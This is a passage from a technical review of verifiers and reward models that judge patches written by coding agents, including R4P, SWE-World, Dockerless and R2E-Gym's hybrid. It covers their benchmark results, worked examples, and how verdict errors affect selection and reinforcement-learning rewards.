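R4P works without the repository. It reads the issue and four candidate patches, reasons about them in writing, and lists the ones it judges correct. The other patches provide some of the missing context. In the `summary` example, a patch that edits `_middle` would show that `summary` has its own calculation, which would cast doubt on the patch to `median`. If all four patches edited only `median`, R4P would not have this evidence.

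Xu and colleagues trained R4P from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by reinforcement learning. They started with 14,628 test-labelled patches, six for each issue in SWE-Gym, and combined them into 7,599 groups of four with a balanced mix of correct and incorrect patches. The reward for each answer is the share of the *N* patches that it labels correctly:

reward = (number of correct labels) / *N*

With four patches, the reward can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With a single patch it can only be 0 or 1, and a model that guesses gets the full reward half the time, so training often reinforces bad reasoning. If a model guesses independently on four patches, it gets all four labels right only once in 16 attempts on average. Its average reward is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which makes careful reasoning easier to distinguish from guessing.

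The second problem is that GRPO relies on differences in reward between answers to the same question. If every answer labels a single patch "correct", they all get the same reward. Answers that label four patches are more likely to differ in at least one label.

The reward still doesn't show which labels were wrong, or whether the reasoning behind the right ones was sound. One of Xu and colleagues' examples illustrates both problems. When Django loaded middleware (code that processes each web request), it adapted a variable called `handler` even if the middleware then turned out to be unused. Two patches fixed this by keeping the adapted version in a temporary variable. The other two were incorrect because they created the middleware before adapting `handler`. R4P accepted both correct patches and one of the incorrect ones, so three of its four labels were right and its reward would have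 been 0.75. One of those three labels was based on a mistake, because R4P's reasoning for rejecting the other incorrect patch reversed the order of the two steps. Both steps were in the patch, so checking their order didn't require searching the repository.

For the main evaluation, Xu and colleagues used 1,340 patches for 335 issues in SWE-bench Verified, about half of them correct. The general-purpose models also judged the patches in groups of four:

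| Model | Patches labelled correctly | Groups labelled entirely correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 31.9% |
| R4P | 72.2% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before training | 61.9% | 18.5% |

R4P labelled about as many patches correctly as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fewer than GPT-5. It equalled GPT-5 on whole groups of patches, but those scores need some caution because the paper defines a match in two ways. The text requires every patch in the group to be labelled correctly, while the formula only compares the number of patches the model accepts with the number that pass the tests.

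Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B judged 55.9% of patches correctly when it saw them one at a time and 61.9% when it saw them in groups of four. Training on groups raised this to 72.2%. Training on single patches was unstable, and its best result was barely better than ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning. Models that saw one patch at a time also tended to accept too many. Comparing patches can make mistakes easier to notice. For example, seeing `dict.get(value, None)` in one patch can draw attention to a bad attribute access such as `dict.value` in another.

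R4P's accuracy approached 90% when the patches in a group were either very similar or very different, and was lower when they were moderately similar. It was also lower for patches that changed few lines. Each test group seems to contain one patch from each of four agents, and these patches probably vary more than several attempts by one agent would.

R4P has also selected patches from a single agent, which Xu and colleagues had trained using R4P's own verdicts. R4P discarded the patches it classified as incorrect, then chose one of the rest. With 16 candidates per issue, this raised the share of resolved issues from 26.2% to 32.8%. Each verdict takes less than a second on average, compared with about 50 seconds to run the tests.

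### SWE-World: predicting the test report

The reward model in SWE-World imitates a test run. The earlier YES/NO scorers took a trajectory as input, but Sun and colleagues give their model the issue, the final patch, the test command and the test code. They also give it the reference patch and a short bug analysis that another model wrote from the reference patch and the tests.

The reward model reasons through the test run and writes a report predicting which tests will pass or fail. It then outputs a reward of 1 if it predicts that all of them will pass, and 0 otherwise. For the patch that changes only `median`, it would have to follow the test's call to `summary`, find that the result comes from `_middle`, and predict a failure. A person can check the report for mistakes more easily than a single score.

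Sun and colleagues trained the model on about 21,000 examples from real test runs, half successful and half not. Real runs provide the correct report but no reasoning, so they gave a larger model the true result and had it write an explanation as if it did not know the outcome. Another model then filtered out explanations that gave the answer away. In an experiment with 4,000 examples, including these explanations raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

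With the full training set, the 32-billion-parameter version predicted the test verdict correctly for 75.4% of patches, and a 72-billion-parameter version for 77.0%. About 55% of the patches seem to have been correct, judging by the published precision and recall, so always predicting success would have scored about 55%. GLM-4.7, a general model with the same inputs and no special training, reached 76.8%. Training therefore made a smaller model about as accurate as a strong general one, but both still misjudged nearly a quarter of the patches, even though they were given the tests and a correct solution.

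For selecting patches, Sun and colleagues queried the 32-billion-parameter model three times per candidate and averaged the rewards. On SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt by their agent resolved 55.0% of issues. With eight attempts, the results were:

| Verifier | Best@8 | Gain over one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym's learned verifier | 59.4% | 4.4 |
| OpenHands critic | 59.6% | 4.6 |
| SWE-World's reward model | 68.2% | 13.2 |

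Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning about the tests, arguing that scorers that read long trajectories pick up a lot of noise. But the two earlier verifiers had neither the tests nor the reference patch, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of predicting a report from the benefit of these extra inputs. It also doesn't show how well the reward model would perform on an open issue.

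The reference patch may also have improved the candidates. A companion model in SWE-World simulated the output of the agent's commands, and that model had access to the reference patch, although the agent did not. The simulated output may have given the agent hints, so even the 55.0% might be higher than the same agent would achieve on new issues with only simulated feedback.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tests a verifier that also has the reference patch and the developers' tests, but can explore the whole repository. With Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three main kinds of error was incomplete tracing, where the agent assumed what a function did without following the execution path. A verifier with access to the code may therefore still not find out whether `summary` calls `median`. The method also depends on test patches, which the paper acknowledges limits where it applies.

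### Dockerless: questions, searches and a verdict

Dockerless doesn't need the text of the tests, although it searches for existing ones as evidence. Zeng and colleagues built it on Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model than the others here. It judges a patch in three steps:

1. The model reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions. They ask where the fix belongs, how the code should behave, which tests would confirm it, or what else might break.
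2. A separate sub-agent investigates each question with commands that only read files. It looks for relevant tests first, then for the source of the error and the surrounding code, and returns a short answer with file names and line numbers.
3. The model reads the issue, the reference patch, the candidate patch and the answers, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The relative probabilities of the two outputs give a score between 0 and 1.

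For the `summary` issue, one question might be where `summary` computes the median. The sub-agent would find `_middle` in `report.py`, and the judge could then see that the candidate changed something else.

The sub-agents receive the issue, the reference patch and their question, but not the candidate patch. They gather evidence about the developers' solution and the code around it. If a candidate solves the issue through a function that the developers' patch never touched, the sub-agents may not look at that function, and the judge has no tools to look it up.

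To create training examples, Zeng and colleagues had a larger model, GLM-5, carry out all three steps on patches with known test results. They kept only the examples in which GLM-5's verdict matched those results. These examples came from 3,700 issues in SWE-Gym and Multi-SWE-RL, which covers several programming languages.

They evaluated Dockerless on 500 patches from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, another multi-language benchmark. Half of the patches in each set were correct. The AUC values below are multiplied by 100, so chance is 50:

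| Verifier | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands critic | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| SWE-Gym's verifier | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| R2E-Gym's verifier | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSWE's learned verifier | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 as judge | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| GLM-5 as judge | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| Dockerless | 81.0 | 72.1 |

Dockerless leads on both sets, beating GPT-5.4 by 5.1 points on the first and 12.6 on the second. All the verifiers except the OpenHands critic did worse on the multi-language set.

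The AUCs of Agentic Rubrics (0.886, without a reference patch) and Dockerless (0.810) aren't comparable, because Agentic Rubrics scored patches from one fairly weak model, while Dockerless judged a balanced mixture of patches from several models. No experiment has run both on the same patches.

Zeng and colleagues also describe a correct patch that differed in form from the developers' version. The issue concerned the colour of a small text label on a matplotlib axis. The developers added a helper variable, while the candidate put the condition directly into the existing line. The candidate passed the tests. Dockerless scored it 0.996, DeepSWE's verifier scored it 0.035, and a measure of textual similarity to the reference patch gave 0.468. Dockerless had found that the fix needed to cover both the horizontal and vertical axes, which the candidate did. This illustrates why matching text is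 a poor way to judge code, but one selected example can't show how often Dockerless recognises an alternative solution.

### How much the reference patch contributes

Dockerless's lead over other verifiers could come from exploring the repository, from the reference patch or from its training. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of questions on the SWE-bench Verified set, which isolates part of the effect of exploration:

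| Questions | AUC × 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 81.0 |
| 6 | 79.6 |
| 8 | 80.3 |

With no questions, and so no search of the repository, Dockerless scored 78.3, which is 11.6 points above DeepSWE's verifier, the best earlier trained verifier. Searching added 2.7 points, about a fifth of the total lead of 14.3. This gain is uncertain because an AUC near 0.8 on 500 patches has a standard error of about two points, and the results for four, six and eight questions differ by up to 1.4 points with no clear trend. The model had also learned to judge with answers in its prompt, so removing the answers may have lowered its score.

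The reference patch probably explains much of the remaining lead over the trained verifiers, which were designed to score an attempt without a known solution. Zeng and colleagues don't describe giving them one. In the `summary` example, a reference patch that edits `report.py` strongly suggests that a change to `stats.py` alone won't work, even before anyone searches the code.

Access to the reference patch can't explain Dockerless's lead over GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, because the prompt for these judges, printed in the appendix to *Dockerless*, also includes it, along with the issue and the candidate patch. But the general models returned only a 0 or a 1, while Dockerless produced a continuous score, and this can make a large difference to AUC. Suppose a verifier gives two correct patches scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones 0.55 and 0.2. Its AUC is 1, because every correct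 patch ranks above every incorrect one. If it could answer only yes or no, with a cut-off at 0.5, it would accept three of the patches. Two of the four comparisons between correct and incorrect patches would then be ties, each worth half a point, and the AUC would fall to 0.75. GPT-5.4 might therefore have come closer to Dockerless, or overtaken it, if Zeng and colleagues had recorded its confidence as well as its answer.

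Dockerless suits past commits better than new issues because it needs the reference patch. Zeng and colleagues did not test it without the patch, so its accuracy on new issues is unknown.

One possible workaround is to have a strong agent write a substitute reference patch. Raghavendra and colleagues tried a simpler version, ranking candidate patches by their similarity to a fix written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. This did worse than having GPT-5 judge each patch directly, by 2.1 points on Qwen3-32B's patches and 0.6 on Qwen3-Coder's. Dockerless might make better use of a substitute because it doesn't simply reward similarity, but a wrong substitute would lead it to generate the wrong questions.

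## Combining generated tests with learned scores

Generated tests show how a patch behaves when it runs, but they often give correct and incorrect patches the same score. Learned scores rarely tie, but they can depend on how confident the agent sounded. *R2E-Gym* combines the two methods in a hybrid verifier. With 26 candidate patches per issue, the hybrid selected a correct patch for 51.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, seven to eight percentage points more than either method alone.

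### The hybrid rule

The rule has three steps:

1. Rank the candidates by learned score and discard all but the top *n*.
2. Run the repository's existing tests on the remaining patches. A patch that falls short of the best result among them gets no points for generated tests.
3. Add the number of generated tests each patch passes to its learned score, and select the patch with the highest total.

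For a patch *k* that gets through the first two steps, the total is

hybrid score(*k*) = number of generated tests that *k* passes + learned score of *k*.

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, while each test is worth a full point. After the first step, the learned score therefore only breaks ties. Suppose that *n* is 3 and that four patches have the same results on the existing tests:

| Patch | Learned score | Generated tests passed, out of 10 | Hybrid score |
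|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 8 | 8.70 |
| B | 0.62 | 8 | 8.62 |
| C | 0.95 | 5 | 5.95 |
| D | 0.12 | 9 | discarded |

The tests alone would select D and the learned score alone would select C, but the hybrid selects A.

If A is correct, both tests it fails must be faulty. D passes at least one of those two, so if D is incorrect, that test is toxic. Rejecting C is right only if C has a mistake, rather than valid behaviour that the tests wrongly reject. The choice between A and B depends entirely on a 0.08 difference in the learned score.

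The hybrid fails if D is the only correct patch. Take the `median` bug again, with these ten generated tests:

| Tests | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sorted lists of four values | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Three unsorted lists of four values | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One list of six values | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One test with a bad import | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 9 |

A and B average the two middle values only when the list has four elements. C does the same but doesn't sort the list. D works for every even length, but its agent couldn't get a script to run and finished by saying that it wasn't sure about the fix. The other three agents ran the example from the issue, got 2.5 and reported success. A learned verifier that relied on those comments could produce the scores above. The hybrid would then discard D before counting any tests and select A, which is wrong for six values. With *n* = 4, D would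 have won with 9.12. The published formula doesn't specify *n*. A small *n* limits the damage from toxic tests, but it also prevents the tests from correcting the learned verifier's worst mistakes.

The order of the first two steps also matters. Suppose D had passed every existing test, while A, B and C had each failed the same outdated one. If the regression filter ran first, A, B and C would get no points for generated tests. The cut would then remove D, and the learned score alone would decide the result. *R2E-Gym* avoids this by making the cut first, although its project page describes the tests as the first filter and the learned score as the second.

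Cutting low-scoring patches first may also help with patches that change nothing, which can cause the tests-only rule to eliminate correct fixes. A learned verifier should give such patches low scores, so the cut would usually remove them.

### What each part contributes

*R2E-Gym* tested several versions of the hybrid on the same 26 attempts per issue:

| Selection method | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
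| None (single attempt) | 34.4% |
| Learned score only | 42.8% |
| Existing and generated tests only | 43.7% |
| Learned score and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Hybrid with Agentless's generated tests | 48.8% |
| Hybrid without the top-*n* cut | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection (Pass@26) | 64.4% |

Perfect selection would have added 30.0 points to the score of a single attempt. The learned score alone added 8.4 and the tests alone added 9.3. Combining them added 16.6, nearly the sum of their separate gains, so the tests and the learned score seem to help mostly on different issues.

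Adding the developers' existing regression tests to the learned score raised the result by 4.6 points, and adding generated tests to complete the hybrid raised it by another 3.6 points, or 18 issues. A repository without any tests would miss the larger gain and have to rely on the learned score and generated tests alone. The published comparisons don't include that combination.

The quality of the generated tests also mattered. Tests from *R2E-Gym*'s trained agent added 3.6 points, while Agentless's tests added 1.4. The top-*n* cut added 1.2 points, or six issues. *R2E-Gym* suggests that the cut helps by keeping toxic tests away from low-quality patches. That is plausible, but a difference of six issues in a single set of attempts could also be chance.

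### More tests or more patches

Extra computing time can be used to generate more patches or more tests. With 16 patches per issue and fewer than 16 test-writing runs, *R2E-Gym*'s hybrid resolved 47.6% of issues. Adding five patches raised this to 48.4%, while adding five test-writing runs instead raised it to 49.3%. *R2E-Gym* reports that test-writing runs also usually take much less computing time.

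An extra patch helps mainly when none of the earlier candidates was correct, and only if the verifier then selects it. An extra set of tests applies to every candidate and can break ties among existing patches. This advantage should shrink as tests accumulate, especially if the same model keeps writing tests for the same few cases. The two options differ by only about four or five issues, which is a reason to try more tests first but too small a difference to support a general rule.

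*DeepSWE* (2025) applied hybrid selection to a stronger agent, which Together AI and the Agentica project had trained from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning. A single attempt resolved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The hybrid reached 57.9% with eight attempts and only 59.0% with sixteen, while perfect selection from sixteen would have reached 71.0%. With sixteen attempts, the hybrid thus achieved 58% of the possible gain over a single attempt, close to the 55% in *R2E-Gym*.

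This result supports the method but doesn't independently confirm it, because two of *R2E-Gym*'s lead authors trained DeepSWE's verifiers and the agent's training tasks came from *R2E-Gym*. Together AI also reports that tests alone and the learned score alone could each add more than 10 points. But when Shum and colleagues applied DeepSWE's two verifiers separately to attempts by Qwen3-Coder models, neither added more than about 3 points. How much a verifier helps therefore depends heavily on the agent whose patches it judges.

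### Do tests still help a strong scorer?

The learned verifiers in both hybrids were weak by later standards. On the same Qwen3-Coder-Flash attempts, DeepSWE's learned verifier added 1.6 points, while Shum and colleagues' SWE-RM added 10.4. No 2026 experiment seems to have combined SWE-RM, or a scorer of similar strength, with generated tests to select patches. It is therefore unknown whether tests would still add several points, and the available evidence is indirect.

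Adding generated tests may help less when the learned scorer is better, because a better scorer's results may not level off so early as candidates are added. When Sun and colleagues compared verifiers on the same agent's attempts, *R2E-Gym*'s learned verifier gained little after about five candidates, while SWE-World's reward model was still improving at eight. In *R2E-Gym*, adding tests raised results above that plateau. However, SWE-World's reward model takes the developers' tests as input, so its improvement doesn't show that a strong scorer doesn't need test information.

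The value of adding tests also depends on how well they separate correct patches from incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures this for tests written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on examples of DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing tests. When the examples were chosen partly by how well their tests judged patches, the model's tests rejected 64.4% of incorrect patches, up from 59.0%, and accepted 50.3% of correct ones, up from 44.0%. If the higher rates apply to individual patches, a patch with a 50% chance of being correct would have a 59% chance after passing the tests and a 44% chance after failing them.

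Evidence this weak shouldn't override an accurate score, but the hybrid rule allows it to. Suppose patches C and A really do have 95% and 70% chances of being correct, and a model writes one test, which C fails and A passes. The hybrid rule gives C 0.95 and A 1.70, so A wins. Bayes' rule instead multiplies each patch's odds by how much likelier its test result is for a correct patch than for an incorrect one:

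- C's odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19. Failing multiplies them by 0.497/0.644, or 0.77, which leaves a probability of 94%.
- A's odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Passing multiplies them by 0.503/0.356, or 1.41, which gives a probability of 77%.

C remains the better choice by a wide margin. This calculation assumes that the scores are well calibrated and that the test's errors are unrelated to the scorer's. It also treats all tests as equally reliable, although a test that crashes on every patch provides no information about any of them. Still, it suggests that a hybrid with a strong scorer should weight tests by their reliability instead of giving each one a full point.

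Tests written by newer models may deserve more weight, but so far they are expensive. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked agents to write whole test suites from a specification, which is a different task from reproducing an issue. Most models had validity scores between 88% and 96%. Mutation scores, which measure the share of deliberately faulty programs that the tests detect, were lower, at 55.5% for the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, and below 40% for every other agent. Opus 5 took 37 minutes and cost $10.56 per task on average, compared with $0.52 per issue for the agent-written tests in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment.

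### When a verdict is worth its cost

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for the benefit of generating more candidates when the verifier makes mistakes. It covers a system that accepts or rejects each candidate and then submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier rejects them all, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. For a single issue, let

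- *p* be the chance that a patch is correct,
- *t* be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct patch,
- *f* be the chance that it accepts an incorrect one, and
- *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) be the chance that it accepts a patch of either kind.

With *N* independent patches, the chance of submitting a correct one is

success = (*tp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the share of accepted patches that are correct, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one patch. Only the second grows with *N*, so their product cannot exceed the first factor, however many patches are added.

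Suppose an agent fixes an issue in 40% of its attempts and the verifier accepts 90% of correct patches. The table gives the success rate when the verifier accepts either 20% or 10% of incorrect patches:

| Patches | At least one is correct | Success, *f* = 20% | Success, *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% | 57% |
| 4 | 87% | 70% | 76% |
| 8 | 98% | 75% | 85% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% | 86% |

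With one patch, the verifier lowers the success rate, because it sometimes rejects that patch when it is correct. With four patches and *f* = 20%, generating four more raises the success rate from 70% to 75%, while halving the verifier's false acceptances raises it to 76%. Beyond eight patches, only a better verifier would raise the success rate noticeably.

Iyengar found the same pattern in *R2E-Gym*'s published attempts, using only its learned score. With one attempt per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best cut-off policy was to accept everything with one attempt, apply a lenient cut-off with two, and use a stricter one with four or more. With two or more attempts, selecting the highest-scoring patch did better than any cut-off, by 4.4 points at sixteen attempts. However, this method always selects a patch, so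 a cut-off can still be useful to a developer who would rather see no patch than a bad one.

A verifier's error rates also vary between issues. *R2E-Gym*'s learned verifier is more lenient on easy issues, and an issue's average score correlates at 0.59 with how often the agent solves it. As a result, the AUC that Iyengar measured was higher across all issues together (0.79) than within individual issues (0.75).

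Another way to use computing time is to collect several verdicts on each candidate and take a majority vote. This raises the ceiling only if voting multiplies the acceptance rate of correct answers by more than that of incorrect ones. Iyengar tested voting on answers to mathematics and science questions, not on code. On the mathematics set, going from one judge call to nine multiplied the acceptance rate of correct answers by 1.03 and that of incorrect answers by 1.05, so the extra calls didn't help. On the science set, the acceptance rate of incorrect answers fell by a quarter, and success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

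The right balance therefore depends on the agent, the verifier and the budget. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, estimates the error rates from a small set of attempts labelled correct or incorrect, then uses them to allocate the budget. On *R2E-Gym*'s attempts, the cut-offs set by its best version came within 0.33 points of the best choice in hindsight, compared with 2.62 points for a fixed cut-off of 0.5. But in a repository without adequate tests, getting those labels would mean checking patches by hand or borrowing labels from other projects, where the error rates may differ.

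Scoring a long trajectory also takes extra computation because a second model has to read it. *LatentSift* (2026) avoids this by saving the policy's internal states as the policy works. It compares these states with those from earlier successes and failures, then combines the result with a small learned score.

### Checking only a few steps

All these methods are applied after the agent has finished several attempts. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) instead checks some of the agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Its verifier, a trained model with 4 billion parameters, scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives, and the verifier picks one. The verifier judges actions, such as opening a file or submitting a patch, so it doesn't replace a final check of the patch.

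They compared this approach with checking every step and with choosing among three complete attempts. The agent used MiniMax-M2.7 on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the cost is relative to one unverified attempt:

| Method | Issues resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Trained verifier, 3.4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09× |
| MiniMax-M2.7 checks every step | 75.3% | 3.35× |
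| MiniMax-M2.7 chooses among three attempts | 75.9% | 3.50× |
| Perfect choice among three attempts | 82.2% | 3.00× |

Always choosing the best of the three attempts would have gained 6.7 points, but the verifier's choices gained only 0.4. Generating the attempts accounts for most of the cost, so an inaccurate verifier can waste far more than it costs to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, choosing among three attempts raised the result more, from 72.6% to 74.3%, at 4.19 times the cost. Checking a few steps gave almost the same result at 1.13 times the cost.

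Which steps are checked seems to matter more than how many. In preliminary single runs with MiniMax-M2.7 choosing among five proposed actions, checking only the closing phase, about 4% of steps, resolved 76.6% of issues. Checking every fifth step resolved 75.0%, slightly below the unverified agent. This may be because a check near the end can still stop the agent from submitting a bad patch, while the agent would have corrected many earlier mistakes anyway.

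These gains are small. The improvement with MiniMax-M2.7 was 1.7 points, while the unverified agent's results had a spread of 1.4 points across runs. Zou and colleagues also chose the verifier's threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 on 202 issues from the same benchmark, and they counted the small verifier's running cost as zero. The saving over three full attempts is large enough to remain if that cost is included, but more runs are needed to confirm the gain in resolved issues.

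## Learned verdicts as data filters and training rewards

A wrong verdict can do more harm as a reward in reinforcement learning than as a filter for training data, where it adds one bad example to thousands. A mistaken reward makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever earned it, so the same mistake can keep recurring.

### How one wrong score shifts a group

GRPO compares attempts at the same issue by turning each score into an advantage:

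advantage of attempt *i* = (score of *i* − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at the `median` bug. In the last two columns, the verifier mistakenly gives attempt D a score of 1.0 instead of 0.1:

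| Attempt | Correct? | Score | Advantage | Score with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | +1.41 | 0.9 | +0.72 |
| B | yes | 0.6 | +0.47 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| C | no | 0.2 | −0.78 | 0.2 | −1.53 |
| D | no | 0.1 | −1.09 | 1.0 | +1.04 |

The error changes only one score, but it raises the mean from 0.45 to 0.675, so all four advantages change. Training now reinforces the incorrect attempt D most strongly, reinforces A about half as much as before, and discourages the correct attempt B.

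The advantages depend only on how the scores within a group compare, so adding 0.05 to every score or halving them all would leave the advantages unchanged. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that issue. This often happens with real tests, which give only pass or fail. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks from SWE-Gym, with eight attempts per group. In their runs on the original tasks, the rewards differed in only 2,365 of 3,840 groups, or 62%.

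A learned score almost always differs between attempts, so nearly every group affects the policy. That helps if the higher-scoring failures are closer to a fix. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. If four failed attempts score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, their advantages range from −1.34 to +1.34, which is wider than the −1 to +1 that two passes and two failures would produce.

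### Filtering trajectories for fine-tuning

Zeng and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of filters for Dockerless, their verifier that searches the repository. They first collected 16,000 trajectories in a plain Linux image, without the dependencies of each project. Dockerless scored every final patch twice, and they kept the 4,000 trajectories with the highest average scores. They then fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, on different selections and measured the share of issues it resolved on three benchmarks:

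| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| All 16,000 trajectories | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| 4,000 collected in real environments | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |
| 4,000 chosen by Dockerless | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |

Training on all the trajectories did not improve on the base model. Training only on those selected with Dockerless improved on it by 1.0 point on Verified, 6.4 on Multilingual and 3.0 on Pro.

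Small gaps in such a table can easily be due to chance. For a model that resolves about 60% of 500 issues, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, and for the difference between two independent results it is about 3.1 points. Testing both models on the same issues reduces this somewhat, because some issues are easy or hard for both. But two training runs on the same data can produce different models, and the formula leaves out that variation. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained with three random seeds per dataset when they measured gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points from removing or repairing badly tested tasks. Zeng and colleagues report a single result for each selection.

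On Verified, Dockerless's selection beat the real-environment trajectories by 0.6 points, or three issues, which shows only that the two were close. Its 2.4-point lead over a random selection of 4,000 could also be chance on its own, but it beat the random selection by 3.4 points on Multilingual and 3.3 on Pro as well. Three results in the same direction make luck in the choice of issues less likely, but they all come from the same pair of trained models, so luck in training could have affected all three.

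The agent that produced the real-environment trajectories could also run each project's code, so comparing them with Dockerless's selection doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. This difference seems to have mattered most for compiled languages. The model trained on the real-environment trajectories scored 7.0 points higher on Rust and 13.3 points higher on C than the one trained on Dockerless's selection. Zeng and colleagues suggest that compiler errors, which only a working environment provides, explain the gap, but they don't treat results from two languages as proof.

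Sun and colleagues replaced more of the process with SWE-World, which also simulates the output of the agent's commands. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,700 trajectories that SWE-World's reward model had accepted, and it resolved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified. When fine-tuned instead on 5,700 trajectories collected in real containers, it resolved 51.4%, or four fewer issues. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 9,300 trajectories from both sources gave 53.8%.

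Fine-tuning apparently works despite many wrong verdicts. On SWE-bench Verified, 77.9% of the patches that SWE-World's 32-billion-parameter reward model accepted passed the tests. If the rate was similar on the training issues, more than a fifth of the selected trajectories ended in a patch that would have failed. Real tests also accept bad patches. Zhang and colleagues audited patches that passed SWE-Gym's tests and, for 26.1% of them, found an input on which the patch broke existing behaviour. Trajectories that end in a bad patch can still contain useful examples of searching a repository and editing files, which may be why they do limited harm.

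### Equal selectors, unequal rewards

Shum and colleagues tried two equally good selectors as rewards, and the second led to collapse. Its AUC was 0.095 lower, so it misordered nearly ten more of every hundred pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt. In training, each misordered pair at the same issue pushes the policy in the wrong direction, as with attempts B and D above.

The second verifier was also less well calibrated. Shum and colleagues argue in an appendix that well-calibrated scores leave the average training update unbiased, and that calibration errors make the updates biased and noisier. But even a perfectly calibrated verifier can give every attempt the same score, which makes every advantage zero. An error that raises every score by the same amount cancels in the group comparison, so the harmful errors are those that vary between attempts at the same issue, such as overrating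 attempts with a confident closing summary.

The way Shum and colleagues trained the two verifiers suggests another possible cause of the collapse. Each learned from 20,000 examples, but the examples differed:

| | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Successful : unsuccessful examples | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents that made the attempts | Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 only |
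| Source of the issues | several datasets | SWE-rebench only |
| Result as a reward | steady learning | collapse |

The policy in the reinforcement learning experiments was a Qwen model, so the second verifier had to score attempts by a kind of agent that was absent from its training data. This mismatch may have caused the verifier's poor ranking, its poor calibration and the collapse. A high calibration error is a good reason to distrust a reward model, but this experiment doesn't show that calibration alone determines whether training stays stable.

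### Adding a learned score to the test result

Shum and colleagues then used SWE-RM, their finished reward model, together with real tests. The combined reward for an attempt is

- 1 + learned score, if the patch passes the tests,
- −0.5 + learned score, if the agent did not finish, and
- the learned score alone, if the agent finished but the patch fails.

With a learned score of 0.7, these rewards are 1.7, 0.2 and 0.7. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt cannot earn more than a successful one. The tests determine which patches count as successes, and the learned score ranks the attempts within each class, so it can distinguish between attempts even when all of them fail. An unfinished attempt can still earn more than a finished but incorrect one. For example, an unfinished attempt with a score of 0.9 gets 0.4, while a finished but incorrect attempt with a score of 0.2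 gets 0.2.

Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 16 attempts per issue. With the combined reward it resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when they used only the tests. The learned score alone brought faster progress at first but weaker results later, which they put down to errors in the scores. They also tried a reward model with similar selection performance but a lower AUC and worse calibration. The trained policies did as follows on four other benchmarks:

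| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The 3.0-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 issues, about one standard error for such a difference. Training with the combined reward also beat training with the tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of the other four benchmarks. That makes a real benefit more likely, but it remains uncertain without repeated training runs.

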